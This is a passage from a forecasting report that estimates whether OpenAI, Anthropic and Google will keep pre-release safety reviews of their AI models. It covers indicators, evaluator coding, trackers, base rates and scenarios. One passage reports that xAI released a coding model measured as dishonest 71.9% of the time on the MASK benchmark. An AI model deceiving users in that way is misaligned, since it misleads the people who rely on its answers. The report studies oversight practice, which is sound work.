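| Force: competitor clauses | Times a lab lowers a safeguard because a rival's is weaker | Framework pages and system cards, irregular | None publicly known | 1 | Count rivals' models as baseline risk instead |
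| Text: net weakening | Commitments weakened, removed or moved, minus those strengthened | Zhu's counts and the labs' texts, every revision | +14 for xAI (June 2026), +7 for Naver (July) | Over +10, or the loss of a rule that can stop a launch | Tighten trivial rules to offset one big loss |
| Enforcement: penalties | Final fines or orders over a missing, false or inadequate review | California's attorney general and the European Commission, irregular | None publicly known; California's suit against OpenAI is pending | 1 | Promise too little to break |

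### Which indicators move first

Two of these indicators have already reached their worrying values, with xAI's June revision and the loss of controlled uplift trials. In these trials, people attempt a task such as planning a virology experiment with or without a model's help. Anthropic ran them for Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7, according to the Future of Life Institute, and no OpenAI system card had mentioned one since GPT-5's.

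A lab under pressure is most likely to drop slow tests like these, but Anthropic's long laboratory trial had given ambiguous results, so dropping them may have made little difference. The omissions also came before the price cuts of July 2026, so the depth of review can change without a price war. They also give forecasters a lower baseline for measuring any further decline.

The pressure indicators should move first, months before any change in review, but they give many false alarms. For example, prices fell quickly throughout the period in which METR's testing time increased. Falling prices or margins are a reason to check the next few system cards closely, but by themselves they are only weak evidence that review is eroding.

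The next signs of weaker review will probably be dropped tests, shorter testing windows and the reuse of other models' reports for cheaper models, because all three save a lab time without an obvious breach. Labs will probably keep publishing system cards for flagship models for longer, since omitting one is easy to spot and probably illegal in California. If a flagship launches without one, review has probably been weakening for some time.

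A framework's text can change before or after a lab's conduct does. A lab can also judge its models more leniently without changing the text. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, on the "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" under that policy. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. But under a strict rule, the first sign of trouble may be that a lab interprets a test result generously.

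Delays are too rare for their absence to give much warning. At the past rate of two delays in 21 launches, there is about a 14% chance of seeing none in the next 20 launches even if nothing has changed. A single launch that goes ahead unchanged after a disclosed danger would be more informative.

Penalties can confirm that pre-release review has eroded, but they come too late to predict it. The Midas Project complained about GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and no penalty was publicly known ten months later. A first fine might come a year or more after the violation, but it would give every lab a stronger reason to comply from then on.

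### Coding five launches

Forecasters can track the share of launches with a named outside evaluator, but they need a rule for which launches count. Under the main rule used here, a launch counts if the lab has publicly named at least one body that tested the model itself before release for a danger that safety frameworks cover. The lab must hold no stake in that body. A stricter rule also excludes private evaluators that the lab pays, including those it names without saying whether it pays them. Government institutes count under both rules because they are publicly funded.

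The five launches are the flagships of the American labs in the Future of Life Institute's index.

| Launch | Evaluators that count | Left out | Main rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | AISI | – | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI, CAISI, Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular | METR | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo, Dreadnode, Vaultis | – | Yes | No |
| Muse Spark | Apollo, Irregular, Handshake AI | Scale AI and four advisers | Yes | No |
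| Grok 4.1 | None named | – | No | No |

METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly, partly because METR lacked the capacity. Access without a test doesn't count as a review, even when a lab lists the organisation as a partner.

Meta named eight organisations for Muse Spark. One of them, Scale AI, isn't independent because Meta bought almost half of it in 2025. Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio and Frontier Design helped Meta with threat modelling, experiments and interpreting results, but it isn't clear that any of them tested the model independently. The launch still counts because Apollo and Irregular tested the model.

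Google named its three evaluators in its answers to the Institute's survey. Someone coding the release on launch day would have only the model card, so each "no" is worth rechecking a few months later. Google also made minor changes to the model after the tests, but these don't disqualify it, because the rule requires a test before release, not a test of the final version.

Google pays its evaluators, though it says the payment doesn't depend on their conclusions. OpenAI lists only METR and the two government institutes as having no financial ties to it. Meta's payment terms aren't public, so Muse Spark fails the strict rule. Anthropic doesn't say whether it has financial ties to AISI, so Opus 4.7 passes only because government institutes are exempt. Without that exemption, GPT-5.5 would be the only launch to pass.

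xAI's card for Grok 4.1 specifies no outside testing. An evaluator may have worked in secret, but the indicator measures what a lab has disclosed, so the right code is "no" and not "missing". Otherwise a lab could improve the average by saying nothing.

Four of the five launches (80%) pass the main rule, and two (40%) pass the strict one. Both launches that pass the strict rule had tests from a government institute, and Opus 4.7 had no other named evaluator. Another pause at AISI like the one in August could therefore leave a launch like Opus 4.7's with no outside evaluator.

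Five launches are too few to show a trend. If the true share stayed at 80%, a forecaster would still see three or fewer out of five about 26% of the time. They would see five or fewer out of ten only 3% of the time, so the table uses ten launches. A second person should code the launches separately, using a rule written down beforehand.

The same launches provide little information on testing windows. OpenAI and Google said their longest window was 11 to 15 working days, or up to three weeks. But OpenAI's answer may not describe GPT-5.5, because the survey form still listed GPT-5 as its current model, and METR had three weeks with GPT-5. OpenAI, Google and Meta also said they capped evaluators' use of the models, though at a higher limit than the public's. That partly supports the anonymous testers who complained about caps in July.

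### What existing trackers measure

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies twice a year. Seven experts read the evidence on 37 indicators in six areas and grade each area using their own weights, and the Institute averages their grades. In July 2026, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F.

Only six of the 37 indicators concern risk assessment. The others include watermarking, military contracts and whistleblower protection, so a company's overall grade can move in the opposite direction from its reviews. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C in the edition in which it took the lead in risk assessment. For forecasters, the side-by-side evidence in the appendices is more useful than the grades. For example, it shows that none of the nine companies reported commissioning an independent review of its own dangerous-capability tests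 for the models covered.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the index as a sign that the voluntary safety system had begun to erode. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause, but these are changes to written policies, and Anthropic has since paused anyway. The evidence also predates most of the price war.

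The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 disclosure items, including training data, computing power and effects on users. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports the latest average score as 40, down from 58 in 2024. The decline overstates any change in behaviour because the researchers made several items stricter and added companies. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the models covered, including o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, all from the first half of 2025. A company could also gain points by describing its training data while cutting its safety tests.

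The Midas Project's Watchtower follows individual policies and alleged violations, so it is faster and more specific than either index. Gallagher describes one of the clearest public examples of a review result failing to stop a launch. In August 2025, xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model with a dishonesty rate above 50% on the MASK benchmark. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9%, and argued that the rule didn't apply to a coding model.

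The second case is the disputed one in the table. In February 2026 Google released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3, which scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and was therefore covered by that model's evaluations, and later added that it had run further safety tests. A week after the launch, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think was already running on that model. Extra thinking time could explain some of the higher score, so it is best to code the launch as unclear and calculate the share both ways.

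Watchtower collects problems but doesn't count the launches that went well, so it can't provide a rate. It can also find more problems at a lab that publishes detailed promises than at one that publishes almost none. It does show that Anthropic keeps its detailed safety policy separate from the thinner document it wrote to comply with California's law, which a simple count of revisions would miss. A forecaster has to track both documents.

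Automated trackers are cheap but superficial. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used three language models to score the completeness of public documentation for 50 models, for under $3 in total. xAI was among the top companies at about 80%, yet the Future of Life Institute's experts gave it an F. The experts also judged xAI's conduct, while the automated system checked only whether each topic was covered in detail. ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* is useful for alerting forecasters to policy changes at 59 AI platforms, but it gave a "high" rating to an update in which xAI changed its name in its terms of service.

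### The STREAM standard

None of these trackers measures how much time a lab's staff had to consider their test results, but labs should report it under the STREAM reporting standard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of a model's chemical and biological dangers. They cover why a test matters, how the lab built and scored it, how hard staff tried to draw out the model's abilities, the results, human scores for comparison, and the conclusions. A report earns one point for fully meeting a criterion and half a point for including the minimum.

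One criterion concerns the time between test results and release. At a minimum, a lab must say how long the relevant teams had to interpret the results and pass on their conclusions. For full credit, it must give a rough figure, such as dates or a number of days. In the standard's model answer, staff finish testing on December 23, discuss the results from January 1 to 15 and make a recommendation, and the lab releases the model on January 25. Forecasters can use these dates to judge whether the review could have affected the release, as well as how thorough it was, because managers had ten days to act on the recommendation. McCaslin and colleagues see a gap of only hours or days as a sign of a hurried review.

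*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which include giving an example question and stating what result would have changed the report's conclusion. The three reports came out before STREAM, so they provide a baseline but can't show whether labs have adopted it.

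A test can lose much of its value even if a lab keeps running it under the same name. OpenAI gave o3 a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor, o1. The test's makers later recommended a harder version, in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A forecaster counting dropped tests would have recorded no change, even though the easier version had failed to detect a real increase in ability.

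STREAM grades how well a lab reports its tests, not their quality, so a lab that gave its staff one day to consider the results could earn full credit on that criterion by saying so. A forecaster should therefore record the number of days and ignore the grade. If labs start publishing that number regularly, it would be a better measure of how thorough a review is than the testing window, which covers only outside evaluators and ends before anyone has decided what the results mean.

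## Estimating the chance that review lasts

An indicator becomes a forecast once it has a deadline, a threshold and a rule for doubtful cases. The four questions below apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each starts on December 5, 2026 and has two deadlines, the end of 2027 and the end of 2029. The questions don't measure whether a review can stop a release, because a chief executive could overrule every reviewer without triggering any of them.

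### Four questions and their rules

For these questions, a flagship is a new general-purpose model that its lab calls its most capable and that anyone can use by signing up or paying. The wording follows a Polymarket contract on OpenAI's releases, reproduced by Struct, a site that displays prediction-market data. Under that contract, an open beta or a rolling waitlist counts as a release but a closed beta does not. Google's public previews therefore count, but a model that Anthropic sells only to vetted organisations does not.

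| Short name | Event | Rule for doubtful cases | Has it happened at these labs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late report | A lab launches a flagship without publishing its safety test results the same day (Pacific time) | A short card counts as a report if it gives results for at least one danger in the lab's framework | Yes, Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 |
| Untested launch | A lab launches a flagship that no independent outside body tested first | The lab must name the tester within 90 days; access without a test doesn't count | No known case |
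| Short window | In one calendar year, the median published testing window for a lab's flagships is under five working days | The lab or its evaluators must publish at least three windows; a week counts as five days | For one launch, but not for a year |
| Dropped duty | A lab's framework stops committing it to test new frontier models for danger before release | Changing "will" to "may" counts; moving the duty to another published policy doesn't | No known case |

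The late-report question is about whether a lab will repeat something that has already happened. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, which Fortune (2025) called an apparent breach of promises the company had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. The short-window question covers a whole year because one launch has already had a short window. AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 and CAISI had a week, so the median for that launch was only four working days.

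Google's latest flagship model shows why the rule goes by the day rather than the hour. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model's general release on October 13. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published two hours later, described its safety work. The full results are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), whose cover gives only the month. Forecasters should save a copy of such a report on launch day, because they may not be able to prove later when it appeared.

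OpenAI's "Pro" models are the hardest to classify. Mahajan and a co-author (2026), in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, point out that OpenAI launched GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 with a system card that covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking, and that GPT-5.2 Pro had no card of its own either. They later added that a Pro version is probably the same model with extra computing power for each answer, but they still want separate tests because the extra computing power can make a model more dangerous. OpenAI did test the Pro version of GPT-5 on biology, because the ordinary version was close to the High threshold. The rule here excludes Pro versions unless the lab says the underlying model is new. If they counted, a repeat by the end of 2027 would be close to certain.

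### A base rate from framework revisions

In Zhu's count of framework revisions, nine of 12 mostly weakened existing commitments. Dividing nine by 12 gives 75% for the next revision, but 12 cases are too few to take that figure at face value. A common correction is to begin with a uniform prior, which treats every possible rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before looking at the data. The arithmetic is the same as adding one imaginary case of each kind:

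*(9 + 1) ÷ (12 + 2) = 10 ÷ 14 = 71%*

The 95% interval for the underlying rate is 46% to 91%, so the data are compatible with anything from roughly an even chance to a very high one.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind account for five of the 12 revisions, and four of those five mostly weakened commitments. For these three labs, the same method also gives 71% (5 ÷ 7). But the 12 exclude five revisions that Anthropic published with every edit marked. Including them would lower the three labs' figure to 42% if all five mostly strengthened commitments, or raise it to 83% if all five mostly weakened them. Those revisions may have been small, since the one that Zhu checked in full materially changed only five of 61 commitments.

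A revision that mostly loosens a framework can still keep the duty to review, as Anthropic's version 3.0 did. The 71% is therefore a forecast about wording, and the estimated chance of the duty being dropped should be much lower. The tally of cases from other industries gives too wide a range to help with that estimate.

### Base rates for events over time

A late report can happen at any launch, so its base rate has to take account of how long forecasters have been watching. The hazard rate, written λ, is the number of events divided by the number of lab-years, where one lab-year is one lab observed for one year. If the rate stays constant, then over *t* years:

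*chance of no event = exp(−λt)*

The exponential comes from multiplying together the chances of getting through each day without an event. At a rate of 0.173 events a year, a lab has a 99.95% chance of avoiding an event on any one day and an 84% chance of avoiding one for 365 days.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only clear late report in the three labs' combined 5.78 lab-years between January 2025 and December 5, 2026, so the rate λ is 1 ÷ 5.78, or 0.173 per lab-year. The end of 2027 is 1.07 years away, which gives each lab a 17% chance of a late report by then. The chance of a late report from at least one of the three is 1 − exp(−3 × 0.173 × 1.07), or 43%.

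The formula gives a rate of zero for an event that has never happened, which would mean the event is impossible. A standard fix is to count half an event instead of zero.

| Question | Events | Lab-years | Rate per lab-year | At least one lab by end of 2027 | 95% interval | At least one lab by end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late report | 1 | 5.78 | 0.173 | 43% | 1–95% | 80% |
| Untested launch | 0 (counted as 0.5) | 5.78 | 0.087 | 24% | 0–87% | 55% |
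| Dropped duty | 0 (counted as 0.5) | About 9, since the first frameworks | 0.056 | 16% | 0–73% | 40% |

The intervals are wide because a single event could come from a rate many times higher or lower than the one observed. If the true average were 5.6 late reports over this period, there would still be one or none about 2.5% of the time.

The definition of a late report affects the estimate as much as the shortage of data does. The late-report figure for 2027 would rise from 43% to 81% if it counted OpenAI's deep research, which launched 23 days before its report, and Google's disputed Deep Think update. Adding GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro would raise it to 94%.

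Testing windows need a different calculation, because the question covers whole years and few labs publish enough figures. The published windows, converted to working days, give three usable lab-years. OpenAI's median in 2025 was 11 days. Anthropic's was exactly five in both 2025 and 2026, just short of a "yes". One more published window of four days in 2026 would have lowered that year's median to 4.5. Since none of the three lab-years was a "yes", a uniform prior gives a 1 ÷ 5, or 20%, chance of a "yes" in the next year in which a lab has enough published windows.

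These rates apply only if the future resembles the past. Since January 2026, California has required a report by launch day, which is a good reason to lower the late-report rate. But the record since then can't show that the law has worked. There has been no clear case of a late report in 2.78 lab-years, and counting that as half an event gives a rate of 0.18 per lab-year, about the same as for the whole period. Lowering the rate therefore depends on believing that labs take the law seriously.

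### Dependence between labs

If three labs each have a 10% chance of a lapse and their decisions are independent, the chance that none lapses is 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and the chance that all three lapse is 0.1%. If all three would lapse under exactly the same conditions, the chance that none lapses rises to 90%, but the chance that all three lapse rises to 10%.

The labs share many pressures. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) notes that OpenAI (Astra), Anthropic (Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1), Google (Gemini 3.8 Flash) and Meta (Muse Spark 1.3) all released new models in the first week of September 2026. The labs are therefore likely to be rushed at the same time. They have also changed policy in the same direction. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gave up their bans on military use, according to the Future of Life Institute.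 Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead" (quoted by Gallagher).

Copying is a different kind of dependence because it adds risk. Suppose each of three labs has a 10% chance of lapsing on its own, and a 20% chance of following if another lapses first. The chance that at least one of the other two lapses on its own is 19%, so copying adds 0.9 × 0.19 × 0.2, or about 3 percentage points, to each lab's risk. A forecaster who allows for copying should therefore raise the estimates for individual labs and for several lapses together, but leave the chance of at least one lapse at 27%, because some lab still has to lapse first.

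But the three labs don't always move together. When OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra in August 2026, for example, Anthropic saw no need to follow. The final probabilities below weight the result for independent labs at three quarters and the result for labs that move together at one quarter. If each lab has a 10% risk, the combined risk is 23%. The weights are a judgement, but changing them affects the result less than changing the risk for each lab. Equal weights would give 19%.

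### Updating on a new indicator

A likelihood ratio shows how far one observation should move a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that review is eroding at a lab, and the card for the lab's next flagship model then omits a slow laboratory test and reports no replacement. If such an omission would happen 30% of the time when review is eroding and 10% of the time when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 3. A 20% chance equals odds of 0.25 to 1. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 0.75 to 1, which raises the forecast to about 43% (0.75 ÷ 1.75).

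The forecaster then learns that outside evaluators had less time than before. This may have the same cause as the dropped test, since a lab that drops a long test has less need to give anyone long access. The correct ratio therefore compares how often access time shrinks *among labs that have already dropped a test*. If that is 60% when review is eroding and 50% when it isn't, the ratio is 1.2, and the forecast rises from 43% to 47%. Multiplying by 3 again, as if the two facts were unrelated, would give odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69%.

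Forecasters can easily count related evidence about AI evaluations twice. The testers who spoke to Axios complained of short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, described all three problems as "downstream" of evaluators' dependence on companies' goodwill. A forecaster who accepts that explanation should update once on that dependence, and again only if one of the problems gets worse for a separate reason. Several news articles based on the same anonymous testers also count as one observation.

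### Final probabilities

The probabilities in this table are judgements that start from the base rates above. The first number in each pair is for the end of 2027 and the second is for the end of 2029.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | At least one | Assumption that moves the number most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late report | 7% / 19% | 3% / 8% | 10% / 26% | 17% / 40% | California keeps its launch-day rule; without it, about 35% by 2027 |
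| Untested launch | 5% / 14% | 3% / 8% | 8% / 21% | 13% / 33% | Government institutes keep testing; if they stopped for a year, about 20% by 2027 |
| Short window | 4% / 12% | 10% / 27% | 2% / 6% | 14% / 36% | Labs publish few windows; with full disclosure, about 30% by 2027 |
| Dropped duty | 3% / 8% | 2% / 6% | 2% / 6% | 6% / 16% | A change to "may" counts; if only deletion counted, about 2% by 2027 |

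The estimated chance of a late report in 2027 is well below the base rate of 43%, mainly because the law now requires a same-day report and publishing one takes little work. Google has the highest risk because it had the one clear lapse and often releases previews, which its staff may not treat as full launches. A late report would be the easiest of the four events to confirm.

Every flagship model from these labs that was coded for the outside-evaluator indicator had a named tester, and the Argon report's table of contents lists independent external safety testing. The estimated chance of an untested launch is below its base rate because of this evidence and the new agreements with embedded assessors. Google's risk is again the highest, partly because it named Gemini 3.1 Pro's evaluators only after the Future of Life Institute asked.

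Anthropic has the highest risk of a short window because it and its evaluators publish more windows than Google does. A lab that publishes fewer than three a year can't meet the question's conditions, so the 2% for Google is very weak evidence of how long its evaluators get.

The estimated chance that a lab drops its duty to review models is low because California and the EU both expect labs to have a framework, and deleting the framework's central promise would attract attention. The estimate is slightly higher for OpenAI because it was rewriting its framework in August 2026.

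There is about a 65% chance that none of the four events happens at any of the three labs by the end of 2027. This is a much stricter test than whether review survives, because a single report published a day late would fail it. Lapses count as erosion only if they persist. There is about a 15% chance that, by the end of 2029, one of these labs launches two flagships in a row either untested or with a late report. Both figures are judgements.

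### Four scenarios

The scenarios depend on whether the price war continues and whether Congress passes a binding law. The price war counts as continuing if, in 2028, at least two of the three labs cut the price of an existing model by at least 20% or replace it with one that is at least 20% cheaper. A 70% chance of this seems reasonable, because AI prices had been falling for years before 2026.

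To count here, a federal law must be binding, require safety tests or a risk assessment before release, and be in force by the end of 2028. Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* includes mandated risk assessments, safety evaluations and red-teaming among its qualifying requirements. The RAND Forecasting Initiative requires a bill to pass both chambers of Congress and then be signed by the president or enacted over a veto. The scenarios follow RAND in excluding executive orders, because a president can revoke them in a day. The chance of such a law is about 35%. AI leaders' calls for legislation make it more likely than it was in 2025, but a delay before the duties take effect, like the 18 months in the SAFE AI Act, could push them past the deadline.

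The probabilities in the second column assume that the two conditions are independent. The other columns give the chance that each event happens at at least one of the three labs by the end of 2029.

| Scenario | Chance of scenario | Late report | Untested launch | Short window | Dropped duty | None of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price war continues, no law | 46% | 46% | 39% | 41% | 20% | 25% |
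| Price war continues, law in force | 24% | 34% | 26% | 33% | 12% | 38% |
| Price war eases, no law | 20% | 38% | 32% | 32% | 14% | 34% |
| Price war eases, law in force | 10% | 28% | 22% | 27% | 9% | 46% |

Weighting each figure in the last column by the chance of its scenario gives a 32% chance that none of the four events happens by the end of 2029.

These figures change only modestly if the price war eases, because there is little evidence that low prices have already weakened review. The first and third rows are based on the assumption that price pressure raises the yearly risk of a lapse by about a quarter to a half. If it has no effect, those two rows should be the same. The law makes more difference to late reports and untested launches than to short windows, since a legislature can more easily require a test than specify how long it must take. The law's effect is limited because,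 if it takes effect in 2028, it can't prevent a lapse in 2027.

A badly designed law could make matters worse. In comments on one federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that Congress might override state laws before the new federal system could work. Gallagher noted that in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but did not propose any federal requirement for safety frameworks. An earlier House draft, GAAIA, also combined federal rules with limits on state law, but according to LawAI, neither sponsor seemed to have their party leadership's backing. If Congress removed California's launch-day rule without replacing it, the chance of a late report by the end of 2029 could exceed 50%.

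### Existing forecasts

No public forecast matches these four questions exactly. The closest is on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions. *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation* (sandman, 2025) asks about evaluations of dangerous capabilities. In October 2025, 49 forecasters put the chance of a release without one at 60%. The forecast was 51% in June, when the question appeared beside Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024).

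That 60% is compatible with this report's much lower figures for an untested launch. The Metaculus question covers a single year but applies to any frontier model, so a release by a less careful lab could resolve it. xAI, for example, named no outside tester for Grok 4.1.

Metaculus users also forecast whether some leading lab would have no internal safety team. In September 2025 they gave a 64% chance for 2026 and 37% for 2030, according to figures displayed with *Will leading AI labs have their models evaluated for dangerous behavior* (will_aldred, 2024). By June 2026, Metaculus showed that the 2026 question had resolved "yes" but the forecast for 2030 had fallen to 28%. Forecasters apparently expected the lab to have a safety team again by 2030, or to no longer be a leading lab. Either way, one lab's organisational lapse didn't lead them to predict a lasting decline.

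Forecasts of federal regulation disagree widely.

| Forecast | Site | Date | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal law, regulation or order requires safety checks before January 20, 2029 | Metaculus | August 2025 | 35% |
| The same question | Metaculus | October 2025 | 25% |
| US government has a formal veto over frontier releases before 2028 | Metaculus | October 2025 | 10% |
| New federal AI safety requirement in 2026 | Manifold | May 2026 | 26% |
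| US requires testing of frontier models by 2028 | Manifold | February 2026 | 82% |
| US requires a licence to develop frontier models by 2028 | Manifold | February 2026 | 49% |

The 35% comes from Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025), and the last two rows come from Manifold's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?*. Manifold users bet play money, so they lose little if the market's probability is unrealistic. The Metaculus figures predate the events of 2026. A 35% chance of a binding statute is closer to the Metaculus figures than to Manifold's 82%, which seems too high given that Congress had passed none of its three main proposals by December.

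Some forecasters expect safety reviews to affect releases. FutureSearch gave OpenAI about a 9% chance of releasing a clear step-change model before the end of 2026, partly because the company had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds. That forecast depends on much more than safety, including rivals' models, so it doesn't directly estimate how often reviews delay launches.

Insider trading may be another problem in markets on release dates. Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* reports that four Polymarket accounts made over $13,000 between them on bets that OpenAI would release a model by December 13, 2025, which they placed two days before that deadline. If such traders have inside information, a sudden price change may be a better guide to when a model will ship than public analysis, but it would not show how well anyone has tested the model.

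In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, whom Gallagher quotes, made a less formal prediction that safety frameworks "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They were partly right. Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause less than two years later, but none of the three labs has discarded its framework.

### Forecasting records and scores

Recent forecasts have often underestimated AI progress. In October, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the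 end of 2026. It reached 94% by September.

Forecasts for 2025 alone were more accurate. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% against an actual score of 40.7%, and that most other medians were fairly close. The main exception was Cybench, a test of hacking ability, where forecasters expected 62% and models reached 82%.

These scores concern what AI can do, and someone who underestimates benchmark results may still predict companies' behaviour well. But faster progress could bring more launches, and each launch is another chance to skip part of the review. If the three labs released twice as many flagships as expected by the end of 2027, with the same risk at each launch, the chance of a late report would rise from 17% to about 31%.

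The Brier score is a standard way to check such forecasts afterwards. For a yes-or-no question, it is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Suppose one forecaster had given a 70% chance in August that OpenAI would release Astra by September 10, and another had given 40%. OpenAI did release it by then, so the first forecaster would score (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, and the second would score 0.36.

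A forecaster gets the best average Brier score by giving their true belief, but when events are unlikely, it takes many questions to tell good forecasters from bad ones. Suppose the true chance of a late report is 17%. Someone who says 17% will average 0.141, and someone who says 5% will average 0.156. With a gap that small, it would take over 150 independent questions to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence. Asking four questions about each of three labs at two deadlines gives only 24 forecasts, and their outcomes are far from independent.
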